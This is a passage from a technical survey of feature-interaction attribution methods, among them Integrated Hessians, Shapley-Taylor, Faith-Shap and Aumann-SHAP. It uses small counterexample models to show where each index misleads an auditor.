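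Many models don't meet the condition when the maximum order is 2. Bordt and von Luxburg computed every Möbius coefficient for several small tabular models and found that a random forest predicting income relied on interactions of very high order. Nearest-neighbour classifiers had even more, although they tended to be less accurate than models with no interactions. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *INSTASHAP*, prove a matching limit for Faith-Shap. With maximum order k, Faith-Shap can be guaranteed to pass every test about a class of models only if no model in the class has an interaction larger than k, because larger interactions get mixed into the scores.

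An auditor can also use the agreement theorem to check for interactions above the maximum order. If exact Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap scores differ for the same value function, that function must contain such interactions. Matching scores do not rule them out, because the contributions of several such interactions can cancel.

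## Integrated Hessians and other gradient-based scores

Unlike set-based indices, gradient-based indices use what the model does as the input moves gradually from the baseline to its actual values. Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, introduced the best-known one for pairs, Integrated Hessians. The idea is to apply Integrated Gradients to its own output. (A Hessian is the table of a function's second derivatives.)

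### Applying Integrated Gradients twice

Integrated Gradients turns a model F into a score IGᵢ(x) for each feature i. This score is itself a function of the input x, so we can ask how much another feature j contributes to it.

We start with the slope of IGᵢ in the direction of feature j. Raising xⱼ slightly moves the point b + α(x − b) by only α times as much, which puts a factor α inside the integral:

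∂IGᵢ/∂xⱼ (x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ α ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα.

Integrated Gradients then adds up this slope along the line from b to x. At the point b + β(x − b), the factor xᵢ − bᵢ has shrunk to β(xᵢ − bᵢ), and the inner line stops at that point, so it consists of the points b + αβ(x − b). Feature j's contribution to the score of i is therefore

(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

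Swapping i and j gives the same number if the second derivatives are continuous, a property called interaction symmetry. Janizek and colleagues report the two orders separately. All pair scores below add them together, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn do:

IH_{i,j}(x) = 2(xᵢ − bᵢ)(xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

A feature also contributes to its own score, and this contribution is its main effect. The product rule adds a term with the first derivative:

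IH_{i}(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ + (xᵢ − bᵢ)² × ∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ ∂²F/∂xᵢ² (b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ.

Since α and β enter the formulas only through their product s = αβ, the double integral for a pair reduces to a single integral over s, with the weight s × ln(1/s) on the second derivative. This weight is zero at the baseline and at the input, and largest about 37% of the way from the baseline to the input. So a pair's score mostly reflects how the model behaves at intermediate inputs, which may not resemble anything in the training data.

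The scores add up because Integrated Gradients is complete. IGᵢ is zero at the baseline, so the second application divides all of IGᵢ(x) among the features:

IGᵢ(x) = IH_{i}(x) + ½ × Σ over j ≠ i of IH_{i,j}(x).

Summing over i shows that the main effects and pair scores add up to F(x) − F(b), a property Janizek and colleagues call interaction completeness. If all of a feature's pair scores are zero, its main effect is its Integrated Gradients score (self-completeness). The formula has the same form as the one for n-Shapley values of maximum order 2. Integrated Hessians is also linear in the model and depends only on the function the model computes.

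In *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) treat each Integrated Gradients score as an operator that turns one function into another. Applying two operators in a row gives second-order scores, and applying three gives third-order scores. Summing over the last feature always recovers the scores of the order below. This extends the method beyond pairs of features, but the number of scores grows quickly with the order.

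### The XOR example

XOR outputs 1 when exactly one of two features is on, and 0 otherwise. In the preprint of the same paper, Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020) train a small network to compute XOR and use the input with both features off as the baseline. Integrated Gradients gives the both-on input the same scores as the both-off input. Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two inputs by giving the both-on input a negative interaction score.

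The function x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ also computes XOR. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), its slope with respect to x₁ is 1 − 2α. This averages to zero along the line, and the same is true for x₂, so both Integrated Gradients scores at (1, 1) are 0. They are also 0 at (0, 0), because that input is the baseline. Shapley values are 0 at both points too. Any complete method that treats the two features alike must give these scores, because the output at (1, 1) equals the output at the baseline.

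The second derivative ∂²F/∂x₁∂x₂ is −2 everywhere, and the double integral of αβ is ¼, so the pair's score at (1, 1) is 2 × (−2) × ¼ = −1. Each main effect is 0 − ½ × (−1) = ½. The three scores still sum to zero, but they now show that each feature raises the output and that their interaction cancels both increases. At (0, 0), all three scores are zero.

XOR also shows why the method integrates along a path. The trained network is flat around all four possible inputs, so its second derivatives there are zero. A method that uses only the Hessian at the input would find no interaction.

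Janizek and colleagues also compare two sentiment models on the sentence "this movie was not bad". A pre-trained transformer rates it positive with 98.2% confidence, and a smaller convolutional network rates it negative with 97.6% confidence. In the transformer, "not" and "bad" have a positive interaction score, while the smaller network has mostly negative ones, such as "movie" with "bad". A single sentence can't show that a model handles negation in general, though. (The method also did well in benchmarks with known interactions, which a later section covers.)

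### Networks without second derivatives

Many neural networks use the activation function ReLU, which returns max(0, z). Such a network computes a function made of linear pieces joined at sharp bends. The function's second derivatives are zero on every piece and don't exist at the bends, so the formula gives every pair of features a score of zero.

For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is a version of the lender that needs both features. It outputs 1 when both features are on and 0 for the other three on-off inputs, so the interaction is as strong as it could be. But Integrated Hessians gives the pair 0 and each feature 0.15. Completeness fails too, because the scores sum to 0.31 instead of 1.

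Janizek and colleagues solve this by replacing ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve given by ln(1 + e^(βz))/β. A larger β (unrelated to the β in the integrals) sharpens the bend and brings the curve closer to ReLU. The network doesn't need retraining. To justify the swap, they cite a proof by other researchers that it barely changes a trained network's outputs or first-order attributions.

Still, the scores now describe a smoothed model. How much this matters depends on β, as the lender's example shows:

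| Activation | Output with neither, one and both features | Discrete derivative | Integrated Hessians score of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SoftPlus, β = 10 | 0.00, 0.07, 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.34 |
| SoftPlus, β = 1 | 0.31, 0.69, 1.31 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

With β = 1, an applicant who meets one requirement gets about half of the full score, and most of the interaction disappears. As β grows, the pair's score approaches 0.35 and each main effect approaches 0.33. An auditor using this method should report β and check that the smoothed model makes the same decisions as the real one, including on partly masked inputs.

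A large β makes the integral harder to compute, because the second derivative concentrates in a narrow spike that a coarse grid can miss. For a network with one layer and d input features, Janizek and colleagues prove that O(dβ²/ε) integration steps are enough for an error of at most ε, so doubling β quadruples the bound. The proof doesn't cover deeper networks, for which they have only experimental support. In practice, they find that the scores add up approximately with fewer than 300 sample points, and often with about 50.

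SoftPlus may also distort the pattern of interactions. Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found in *H-Sets* that it produced noisy interactions in image classifiers, and switched to a smooth function built from √(z² + τ), where τ sets the amount of smoothing. If two reasonable ways to smooth the same network give different interactions, an auditor can't tell from the scores alone which interactions belong to the original network.

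### The monomial rule and the leak into main effects

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that monomials play the same role for gradient-based methods as pure interactions do for set-based indices. A monomial is a product of powers of features, such as x₁x₂², with each feature measured from its baseline.

If a method is linear and satisfies a continuity condition, its scores for monomials determine its scores for every analytic model, meaning every model that equals its own Taylor series. The continuity condition requires the scores of a model's Taylor approximations to converge to the model's scores as more terms are added. Each approximation is a weighted sum of monomials, so linearity determines its scores, and continuity then determines the model's scores. The result applies to networks with SoftPlus or sigmoid activations, but not to ReLU networks, which aren't analytic.

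Integrated Gradients divides a monomial among its features in proportion to their powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, it gives 100/101 of the output to feature 1, whereas the Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the Integrated Gradients split much more equitable.

Integrated Hessians applies this rule twice. If feature i has power mᵢ and the powers add up to M, the shares of the monomial's value are

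mᵢ²/M² for each feature, and 2mᵢmⱼ/M² for each pair.

Suppose we write out the factors of the monomial and draw two at random, putting the first back before drawing the second. A pair's share is the chance of drawing one factor from each of its two features, and a single feature's share is the chance of drawing that feature both times.

For x₁x₂ with all values equal to 1, the two draws pick the same feature half the time. The pair therefore gets ½ and each feature gets a main effect of ¼, even though neither feature has any effect alone. By contrast, n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pair 1 and each feature 0.

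The next table shows four models at the input (1, 1) with baseline (0, 0). The ReLU row uses the limit of SoftPlus as its sharpness increases.

| Model | Integrated Gradients of 1, 2 | Integrated Hessians of {1}, {2}, {1,2} | Möbius coefficients of {1}, {2}, {1,2} |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁x₂ | ½, ½ | ¼, ¼, ½ | 0, 0, 1 |
| x₁x₂² | 1/3, 2/3 | 1/9, 4/9, 4/9 | 0, 0, 1 |
| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) | ½, ½ | 0.33, 0.33, 0.35 | 0, 0, 1 |
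| x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ | 0, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | 1, 1, −2 |

The first three models have the same value function, yet their pair scores range from 0.35 to 0.5. An auditor can't undo the leak by doubling every pair score, because the size of the leak depends on the shape of the function between the baseline and the input. For x₁⁹x₂, the pair would get only 0.18. The pair score for any monomial in two features is at most half of the output.

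A feature's main effect can consist entirely of interaction, although Janizek and colleagues describe it as what is left of the feature's score after subtracting its interactions. The number does make sense as an explanation of the Integrated Gradients score. In x₁x₂, feature 1's score grows partly because feature 1 itself moves away from the baseline, and the main effect of ¼ is the credit for that movement. But most readers will take "main effect" to mean what a feature does alone, and the feature's Möbius coefficient is the better measure of that.

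A higher maximum order reduces the leak but doesn't remove it. With three applications of Integrated Gradients, the pair in x₁x₂ gets ¾ and each feature gets 1/8. The pure three-way interaction x₁x₂x₃ leaks more, with only 2/9 going to the triple. Butler and colleagues tested third-order scores on a model trained on 500 noisy samples of a known function with two three-way products and one two-way product. The scores matched the structure they expected, but their reference scores came from applying the same method to the true function, so the test could not have exposed the leak.

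### Two corrections and a directional version

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's augmented Integrated Hessians removes the leak for single features and pairs. It first computes their Möbius coefficients, written here as functions of the input, and gives each one directly to its own group. It then applies ordinary Integrated Hessians to the rest of the model:

IH*_T(F) = m_T(F) + IH_T( F − Σ over |S| ≤ 2 of m_S(F) ).

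For x₁x₂, the pair now gets 1 and each feature gets 0. In any model with only two features, the scores equal the Möbius coefficients.

This has two drawbacks. The method no longer relies on gradients alone, because it must also run the model with only one feature or one pair present and everything else at the baseline. Its scores also no longer break down the Integrated Gradients scores. For x₁x₂², Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1/3 and x₂ a score of 2/3, but the corrected scores are 0 for each feature and 1 for the pair, and splitting the pair's score equally gives each feature 1/2.

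Part of each larger interaction still goes to single features. For the monomial x₁x₂x₃, each pair gets 2/9 and each feature gets 1/9. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn's other proposal, Sum of Powers, assigns larger interactions only to groups of the maximum size, as Shapley-Taylor does, so each pair in x₁x₂x₃ gets 1/3 and the single features get nothing. Unlike Shapley-Taylor, Sum of Powers takes powers into account. For x₁x₂x₃², the two pairs that contain feature 3 get 3/8 each and the remaining pair gets 1/4. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that any method is best for every purpose.

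In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) say the leak occurs because Integrated Hessians varies both features at once. Their alternative keeps feature i fully present and treats its attribution as the payoff in a game among the other features. Feature j's Shapley value in that game is its influence on i's attribution. The individual effect of i is its attribution when every other feature is masked.

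For the function x₁ + x₁x₂² at (1, 1), with Integrated Gradients as the underlying attribution, feature 1 has an individual effect of 1 and feature 2 has none. Through their interaction, feature 2 contributes 1/3 to feature 1's score, and feature 1 contributes 2/3 to feature 2's score. Integrated Hessians would instead give feature 2 a main effect of 4/9.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that adding the two directions gives the Sum of Powers score. If the underlying attribution is the Shapley value, the sum is the Shapley-Taylor score. The approach needs no second derivatives, so it works for ReLU networks without smoothing, but it requires attributions for many masked inputs.

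They also found the leak in a small transformer that adds integers. Integrated Hessians assigned a minus sign an effect of its own, although a minus sign affects the sum only through the number that follows it.

### Aumann-SHAP

Belahcen and Mussard (2026), in *Aumann-SHAP*, use the path between baseline and input for a different purpose. They accept the Möbius coefficient as the size of a group's interaction but question the Shapley value's equal split of it among the members. They study counterfactual explanations, where the baseline might be a rejected applicant and the endpoint a changed version of that applicant that the model accepts.

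For a group of features, the method varies each feature independently from its old value to its new one. At every combination of values, it computes the part of the output that no smaller group accounts for. This part is zero while any feature in the group is at its old value, and it equals the Möbius coefficient when all are at their new values. The method then divides each feature's change into m small steps, treats each step as a player, computes the players' Shapley values and sums them by feature.

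With m = 1, this is the usual equal split. For x₁x₂², as the inputs move from (0, 0) to (1, 1), feature 1's share is ½ when m = 1 and 5/12 when m = 2, and approaches 1/3 as m grows. Belahcen and Mussard prove that, for smooth models, the limit is Integrated Gradients applied to the interaction part alone. Computing the shares for a group of k features takes on the order of k(m + 1)ᵏ operations, which is feasible for small groups.

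Aumann-SHAP's new split changed the ranking of features for 17 of 138 applicants (12.3%) in a credit dataset. In a heart disease model, where one three-way interaction was worth 0.0103, the equal split gave cholesterol +0.0034 and Aumann-SHAP gave it −0.0044. Belahcen and Mussard call the positive value a sign error that their method corrects.

That claim is too strong. The two methods agree on the model's outputs and the size of the interaction, and differ only in how they share it. The synthetic test can't show that the path integral is the right rule, because the test's "ground truth" of 1/3 and 2/3 is what the path integral gives. The theorem about smooth models also doesn't apply to the heart disease model, which is a set of decision trees whose outputs change in jumps.

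Categorical features raise another problem because they have no values between the two endpoints. Belahcen and Mussard instead blend the model's outputs at those endpoints, so the shares depend partly on the blending rule.

### Hessians as detectors and sensitivity measures

Other recent methods use second derivatives but don't score each pair. H-Sets, by Mehrotra and colleagues, uses the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels. It starts from an important pixel, adds pixels whose second derivative with that pixel exceeds a threshold, and then scores the whole group with first derivatives along a path. Mehrotra and colleagues avoid scoring with the Hessian because it can vanish where the model is flat.

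This doesn't fully solve the problem, because the search relies on the Hessian at the input, and any pair it misses never gets a score. The threshold, as defined, also excludes strongly negative second derivatives, which can indicate redundancy. A group's score is never negative and never smaller than a subgroup's score, so it is closer to the group's total effect than to its interaction.

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain which earlier tokens led a language model to its next one. (A token is a word or part of a word.) The score of token i is

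Mᵢ × (½ Sᵢ + ½ Kᵢ).

Mᵢ measures how much information flows from the token to the prediction through the model's attention layers, Sᵢ measures the size of the second derivatives, and Kᵢ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the token is masked. In tests on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, HETA outperformed nine other attribution methods. It needs more time and memory than those methods, so Pramanik and colleagues use approximations, and for the largest model they compute second derivatives only in the last six layers.

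HETA gives each token a single non-negative score and gives pairs none, although its Hessian term, Sᵢ, is presented as capturing interactions. Sᵢ uses only second derivatives within one token's numerical representation, not those between two tokens. If a model represents two tokens by one number each and outputs their product, these derivatives are zero, so Sᵢ is zero for both tokens even though the output depends entirely on their interaction. Because Mᵢ depends on the model's internal attention, HETA can also give different scores to two networks that compute the same function, whereas Integrated Hessians gives such networks the same scores.

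## What the mathematics shows that interaction scores cannot reveal

An interaction index reduces a model's behaviour to a short list of numbers, so different models can have the same list. This is a problem for an auditor if the correct answer to the auditor's question differs between those models. A few small functions show how this happens. The two-feature examples all use the baseline (0, 0) and the input (1, 1).

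### Models that agree on every masked input

Set-based indices use only a model's outputs on the 2ⁿ masked inputs, so Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call them "binary features methods". If two models give the same outputs on all of these inputs, every set-based index gives them the same scores, whatever the maximum order.

Consider the models

F = x₁x₂ and G = x₁x₂ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂.

The extra term in G is zero whenever x₁ is 0 or 1, so both models output 0, 0, 0, 1 on the four masked inputs. n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap all give the pair 1 and each feature 0 for both models. But if x₁ drops from 1 to 0.9, F falls to 0.9 while G rises to 1.17.

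Suppose x₁ is an applicant's income, scaled so that 0 is the reference income and 1 is the applicant's own, and x₂ is the repayment record. F belongs to a lender that always prefers a higher income. G might belong to a lender with a scheme for moderate earners. G's output peaks at x₁ = 2/3, so this applicant already earns too much for the best score. A raise would help the applicant with the first lender and hurt with the second, but no set-based score can distinguish the two models. Some audits offer perfect reconstruction of the masked outputs as evidence about a model's reasoning, but it is equally consistent with both models.

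The scores are also a poor guide to how the features interact near the input. The mixed second derivative ∂²/∂x₁∂x₂ measures how much a small increase in one feature changes the effect of a small increase in the other. At this applicant's input, it is +1 for F and −2 for G. A small increase in one feature therefore raises the other's effect in F and lowers it in G, although the pair scores +1 in both models.

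Methods that evaluate the models between the endpoints can separate them. Integrated Hessians gives {1}, {2} and {1,2} the scores ¼, ¼, ½ for F and −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 for G. The finer grid that Belahcen and Mussard use also separates them. As its steps shrink, income's share of the interaction approaches ½ for F and 0 for G. However, a share of 0 is a poor answer for an applicant whose score would fall after a raise.

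### Models that agree along the straight path

Integrated Hessians has a blind spot of its own, because it uses derivatives only on the straight line from baseline to input. Take

H = x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴.

On that line x₁ equals x₂, so the extra term and its first and second derivatives are zero. Integrated Hessians therefore gives H the same scores as x₁x₂, including +½ for the pair. But H outputs 1 when either or both features are present and 0 when neither is, so its discrete derivative is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. With a maximum order of 2, all six set-based indices described earlier give the pair −1.

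So one kind of index indicates synergy and the other redundancy, and both are right, but about different inputs. For a smooth model, the discrete derivative of two features equals the integral of the mixed second derivative over the whole rectangle between baseline and input. For H, the mixed second derivative is 1 − 12(x₁ − x₂)². It is +1 on the diagonal, negative where the features differ by more than about 0.29, and −11 at the two corners where only one feature is present. Its average over the square is −1.

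If income and repayment record rise together for most applicants, those applicants lie near the diagonal and Integrated Hessians describes them better. If a lender has many high earners with poor records, the set-based score is the better warning. Neither score shows which case applies, so the auditor has to find out from data about the applicants.

It's tempting to compute both kinds of score and trust them when they match those of a familiar model. That isn't safe either. Consider

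K = 3x₁x₂ − 2(x₁x₂)².

The function K = 3x₁x₂ − 2(x₁x₂)² outputs 0, 0, 0 and 1 on the masked inputs, just as x₁x₂ does, so interaction scores computed from those outputs are the same for both functions. Integrated Hessians also gives both functions the same scores, because its monomial rule splits both x₁x₂ and (x₁x₂)² into ¼ for each feature and ½ for the pair, and K's coefficients, 3 and −2, add up to 1. An auditor with both sets of scores therefore can't distinguish K from x₁x₂, even though raising x₁ slightly at the input lowers K and raises x₁x₂.

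| Model | Möbius coefficients of {1}, {2}, {1,2} | Integrated Hessians of {1}, {2}, {1,2} | Slope in x₁ at the input | Mixed second derivative at the input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = x₁x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ½ | 1 | 1 |
| G = x₁x₂ + 3x₁(1 − x₁)x₂ | 0, 0, 1 | −1/3, 2/3, 2/3 | −2 | −2 |
| H = x₁x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)⁴ | 1, 1, −1 | ¼, ¼, ½ | 1 | 1 |
| K = 3x₁x₂ − 2(x₁x₂)² | 0, 0, 1 | ¼, ¼, ½ | −1 | −5 |

These functions are contrived, and a trained model may well be smoother between the baseline and the input. But an auditor who wants to rely on that smoothness can't confirm it from the scores and has to run the model at intermediate values.

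### Averages over contexts

The next blind spot doesn't involve intermediate values at all. It appears in models whose features are simply on or off.

*Representable but Unlearned* (Khodagholi and Yousefi, 2026) studies models that predict how well small interfering RNAs silence a gene. These molecules have two strands, and chemists can modify either one. To measure an interaction, the study compares four versions of a molecule: unmodified, modified on one strand, modified on the other, and modified on both. This comparison gives a discrete derivative in one fixed context. A counterexample in the paper shows that an interaction index can be nonzero even when this derivative is zero.

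The model is θab(1 − z), where a, b and z are each 0 or 1 and θ sets the size of the effect. Features a and b act together, but only when z is absent. The baseline is (0, 0, 0) and the input is (1, 1, 1). For the pair {a, b} there are two contexts:

- Without z, the discrete derivative is θ − 0 − 0 + 0 = θ.
- With z, all four outputs are 0, so the discrete derivative is 0.

The Shapley interaction index gives each context a weight of ½, so the pair scores θ/2.

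For a lender, z could be a fraud flag that forces a rejection. If an applicant with a steady income and a clean record has this flag, the output is 0, and it would still be 0 without the steady income, the clean record or both. Income and record therefore have no joint effect for this applicant, but the index still equals half the joint effect they would have without the flag.

Other indices mix the contexts too. With a maximum order of 2, Faith-Shap also gives the pair θ/2, and Shapley-Taylor gives it 2θ/3. With a maximum order of 3, both give θ to the pair and −θ to the triple. An auditor who adds these two scores gets the correct answer of 0 for the flagged applicant, but one who reads only the pair's score is further from 0 than with a maximum order of 2.

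The designer chooses the weights on the contexts. *When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) allows any weights that form a probability distribution. One choice is to put all the weight on the context in which every other feature is present. This rule would give the flagged applicant's pair a score of 0, and it satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. It fails efficiency, so an auditor who requires scores to add up to the output cannot use it.

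Averaging can also hide interactions completely. Suppose a model with three features outputs 0 when none or all of them are present, 1 when exactly one is present, and −1 when exactly two are. The discrete derivative of any pair is −3 without the third feature and +3 with it, so the two cancel when averaged. With a maximum order of 2, the Shapley interaction index, n-Shapley values and Faith-Shap therefore give every feature and every pair a score of 0. In the three-feature example from *Dimensions of Power*, the Shapley values were also all zero, but the pair scores exposed the cancellation. Here, only a score for the triple shows that the output depends on the features.

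This kind of loss is unavoidable for a linear index with fewer scores than the value function has outputs. With 20 features and a maximum order of 2, an index has 210 scores, while the value function has 1,048,575 masked outputs besides the baseline. The outputs can therefore change in at least 1,048,365 linearly independent ways without changing any score.

*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) proves that, with three or more features, Shapley values do not determine which order of adding features one at a time keeps the output as high as possible along the way. The possible orders fall into at least two classes. For any model and any of these classes, some change to the model moves all the best orders into that class but leaves every Shapley value the same. The paper attributes this to the linearity axiom. Its theorem covers only single-feature scores, though, and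 pair scores remove some of the ambiguity.

### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, January 2024) generalized counterexamples like these by proving theorems about the single-feature scores of complete and linear methods.

An auditor might use the scores to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with income near the input. Any rule for doing this has a sensitivity, which is how reliably it reports "rises" when the output rises, and a specificity, which is how reliably it reports "falls" when the output falls, both measured in the worst case over a class of models. Someone who ignores the scores and guesses "rises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever percentage the guesser uses. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based on the scores can achieve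 a sum above 1.

The result requires a class of models flexible enough to bend between the reference values and the input. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Linear models don't, and their scores do reveal the slope. The reference values must also be some distance from the region the auditor is asking about. Otherwise completeness would tie the scores to the model's behaviour in that region.

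With a single baseline, the reason is the same as for the one-feature models x and 3x − 2x², which share a score of 1 but slope in opposite directions at the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give a score of zero to any term r(x₁) that equals zero at both the baseline and the input, however steep it is at the input. Adding such a term to any model can therefore reverse its local response to income without changing the scores. Any rule that uses only the scores then gives the same answer for the original and modified models, so it is wrong about one of them.

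The problem here comes from completeness, which does not guarantee quality. It requires the scores to account for the difference between two outputs, and that difference may have little to do with the slope at the input. The gradient at the input isn't complete, but it is that slope by definition.

Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly, which takes one extra run for a narrow question such as the effect of a 10% raise. For broader questions about a neighbourhood of inputs, they prove that enough queries give a reliable answer, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together. For example, with five values per feature, a pair needs 25 runs and a group of ten features needs almost 10 million. Direct queries are therefore practical for a specific pair of features, but not for every combination in a long document.

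### Whether the theorems extend to interactions

Nobody appears to have published an extension of these theorems to interaction indices. Bilodeau and colleagues cover groups of features in an appendix, but only for additive behaviour near the input, and the models in their counterexamples are also additive. The appendix therefore doesn't address scores for the joint effects of features.

The closest result on groups is in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proves that linear single-feature attributions fail even on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can succeed. *Sum-of-Parts* presents this as a more hopeful conclusion than that of Bilodeau and colleagues. The result supports scoring groups for their total effect, but not for their interaction.

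*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) has a similar name but addresses a different problem. When two features carry nearly the same information, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders. No ranking can then be at once faithful to each model, stable across the models and complete. The paper proves this for rankings of single features, with a four-line core argument and a check in the proof assistant Lean.

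The functions K and x₁x₂ have identical set-based and Integrated Hessians scores. Any rule based only on those scores must therefore give the same answer for both models about whether income helps near the input, and about whether income and record reinforce each other there. For each question, that answer is wrong for one of the models. This counterexample refutes the general claim that these scores reveal local behaviour, without requiring a new theorem.

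A proper extension of the 2024 theorems to interaction scores would have to cover every complete and linear interaction index, as well as other inputs and baselines, and specify when a class of models is rich enough. Until someone proves it, an auditor can use K as a counterexample but shouldn't cite the theorems as results about interaction scores.

### The defence that an index answers its own question

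Defenders of these methods reply that a score correctly summarises a stated set of queries to the model. Sarpong and Commey give an example of what they call "disagreement without error". Moving the baseline for x₁x₂ from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the Integrated Gradients scores from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, because feature 1 then stays fixed. Both results are correct because they describe different changes to the input.

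*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) makes a similar distinction. SHAP divides the model's numerical output, while a counterfactual explanation gives a changed input that gets a different decision. So it would be unfair to call SHAP wrong for not identifying what a rejected applicant should change.

This defence works for every example above. The score θ/2 is the average of θ and 0, and −1 is the average of H's mixed second derivative over the square.

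Critics answer that people don't read the scores this way. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) responds to the objection that Shapley values and logic-based measures of a feature's relevance are simply different things, and finds no meaning for the scores that wouldn't mislead human decision-makers. It also notes that early work promoted Shapley values with much plainer claims, such as that a feature with no influence would score 0.

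The first part of that reply goes too far, since an average over contexts has a clear meaning that an auditor can state. The second part is harder to dismiss. Someone who reads "income and repayment record interact: +0.5" in a report may take it as a description of this applicant. A precise report would instead read "averaged over files with and without the fraud flag, the joint effect is 0.5; on this file it is 0", and the average adds very little once the value for this file is given.

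An exact, nonzero pair score shows that the model isn't simply adding the two features' effects. This holds for any of the set-based indices with a maximum order of 2, and for Integrated Hessians if the model is smooth. But a score of zero may come from cancellation, as in the three-feature example, so it can't rule out that the model uses a forbidden combination such as age with postcode.

Interaction scores also support conclusions only about the model the auditor tested. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared SHAP scores for pairs of models that gave the same predictions, using 24 datasets and 93,510 comparisons. In 35.4% of cases, the two models' scores had a rank correlation below 0.5. Models of the same type tended to agree, while tree-based and linear models often did not. The study's scores are for single features, and "same predictions" means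 the same yes-or-no answers on the data. Two such models can still output different probabilities and behave differently on masked inputs. A replacement model therefore needs its own audit, even if it makes the same decisions as the original on every past case.

A score that is correct for the model can still be wrong about the world. Khodagholi and Yousefi distinguish whether an explanation describes a model faithfully from whether the model's prediction agrees with a measured effect. In their RNA data, 140 measured interactions had a standard deviation of 0.222, but those predicted by a graph neural network had one of only 0.0016. A perfect interaction index would correctly show almost no interactions in this model, but a chemist who inferred the same about the molecules would be badly wrong.

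For questions about a single file, direct queries also often take fewer model runs. The auditor can test a pair of features by running the model on the full file, the file without each feature, and the file without both. With 20 features, testing all 190 pairs this way takes 211 runs, while an exact average over contexts can take more than a million. The extra runs are worthwhile when the auditor's question covers many contexts, such as how a lender's model treats application forms with different fields left blank.

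## Small models with known answers, and where each index misleads

A model with three on-off features has only eight possible inputs, so an auditor can list every output and see exactly how the features combine. If the scores are still misleading, the cause is either the index or how the auditor read it. Two features would be too few for this test, because n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap would all agree at a maximum order of 2.

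### An alarm that needs two of three signs

Suppose a bank's fraud monitor outputs 1 (alarm) when at least two of three warning signs are present, and 0 otherwise. The baseline has no signs and the input has all three. A single sign doesn't trigger the alarm, so its Möbius coefficient is 0. Each pair's coefficient is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The three pair coefficients add up to 3, but the output with all three signs is 1, so the triple's coefficient is 1 − 3 = −2.

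An explanation with a maximum order of 2 has no score for the triple, and the indices put its −2 in different places:

- Shapley-Taylor splits it equally among the pairs. Each pair gets 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, and each sign gets 0.
- Faith-Shap gives each pair half of the triple's coefficient and each sign minus one sixth of it. Each pair gets 1 − 1 = 0, and each sign gets 0 + 2/6 = 1/3.
- Integrated Hessians needs a model that also accepts values between 0 and 1. The multilinear form x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃ is the chance of an alarm if sign i appears independently with probability xᵢ. Each two-way product gives ½ to its pair and ¼ to each of its features, and the three-way product gives 2/9 to each pair and 1/9 to each feature. Each pair gets ½ − 4/9 = 1/18, and each sign gets ¼ + ¼ − 2/9 = 5/18.

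| Index | Each sign | Each pair | All three signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley-Taylor, maximum order 2 | 0 | 1/3 | no score |
| Faith-Shap, maximum order 2 | 1/3 | 0 | no score |
| Integrated Hessians | 5/18 | 1/18 | no score |
| Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap or n-Shapley, maximum order 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 |

The scores in every row add up to 1, yet an auditor would draw opposite conclusions from them. The Shapley-Taylor scores make the alarm look entirely dependent on combinations of signs. The Faith-Shap scores make each sign seem to contribute a third of the alarm independently, with combinations irrelevant. Integrated Hessians assigns five sixths of the output to single signs, so the monitor looks almost additive.

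Faith-Shap is the dangerous index for an auditor looking for forbidden combinations, because it scores every pair zero even though the alarm requires at least two of the three signs. For any pair, the discrete derivative is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 without the third sign, because the second sign triggers the alarm, and 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 with it, because one of the three signs is then redundant. Faith-Shap weights these two values equally, so they cancel. Shapley-Taylor puts two thirds of the weight on the value without the third sign, so each pair scores 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

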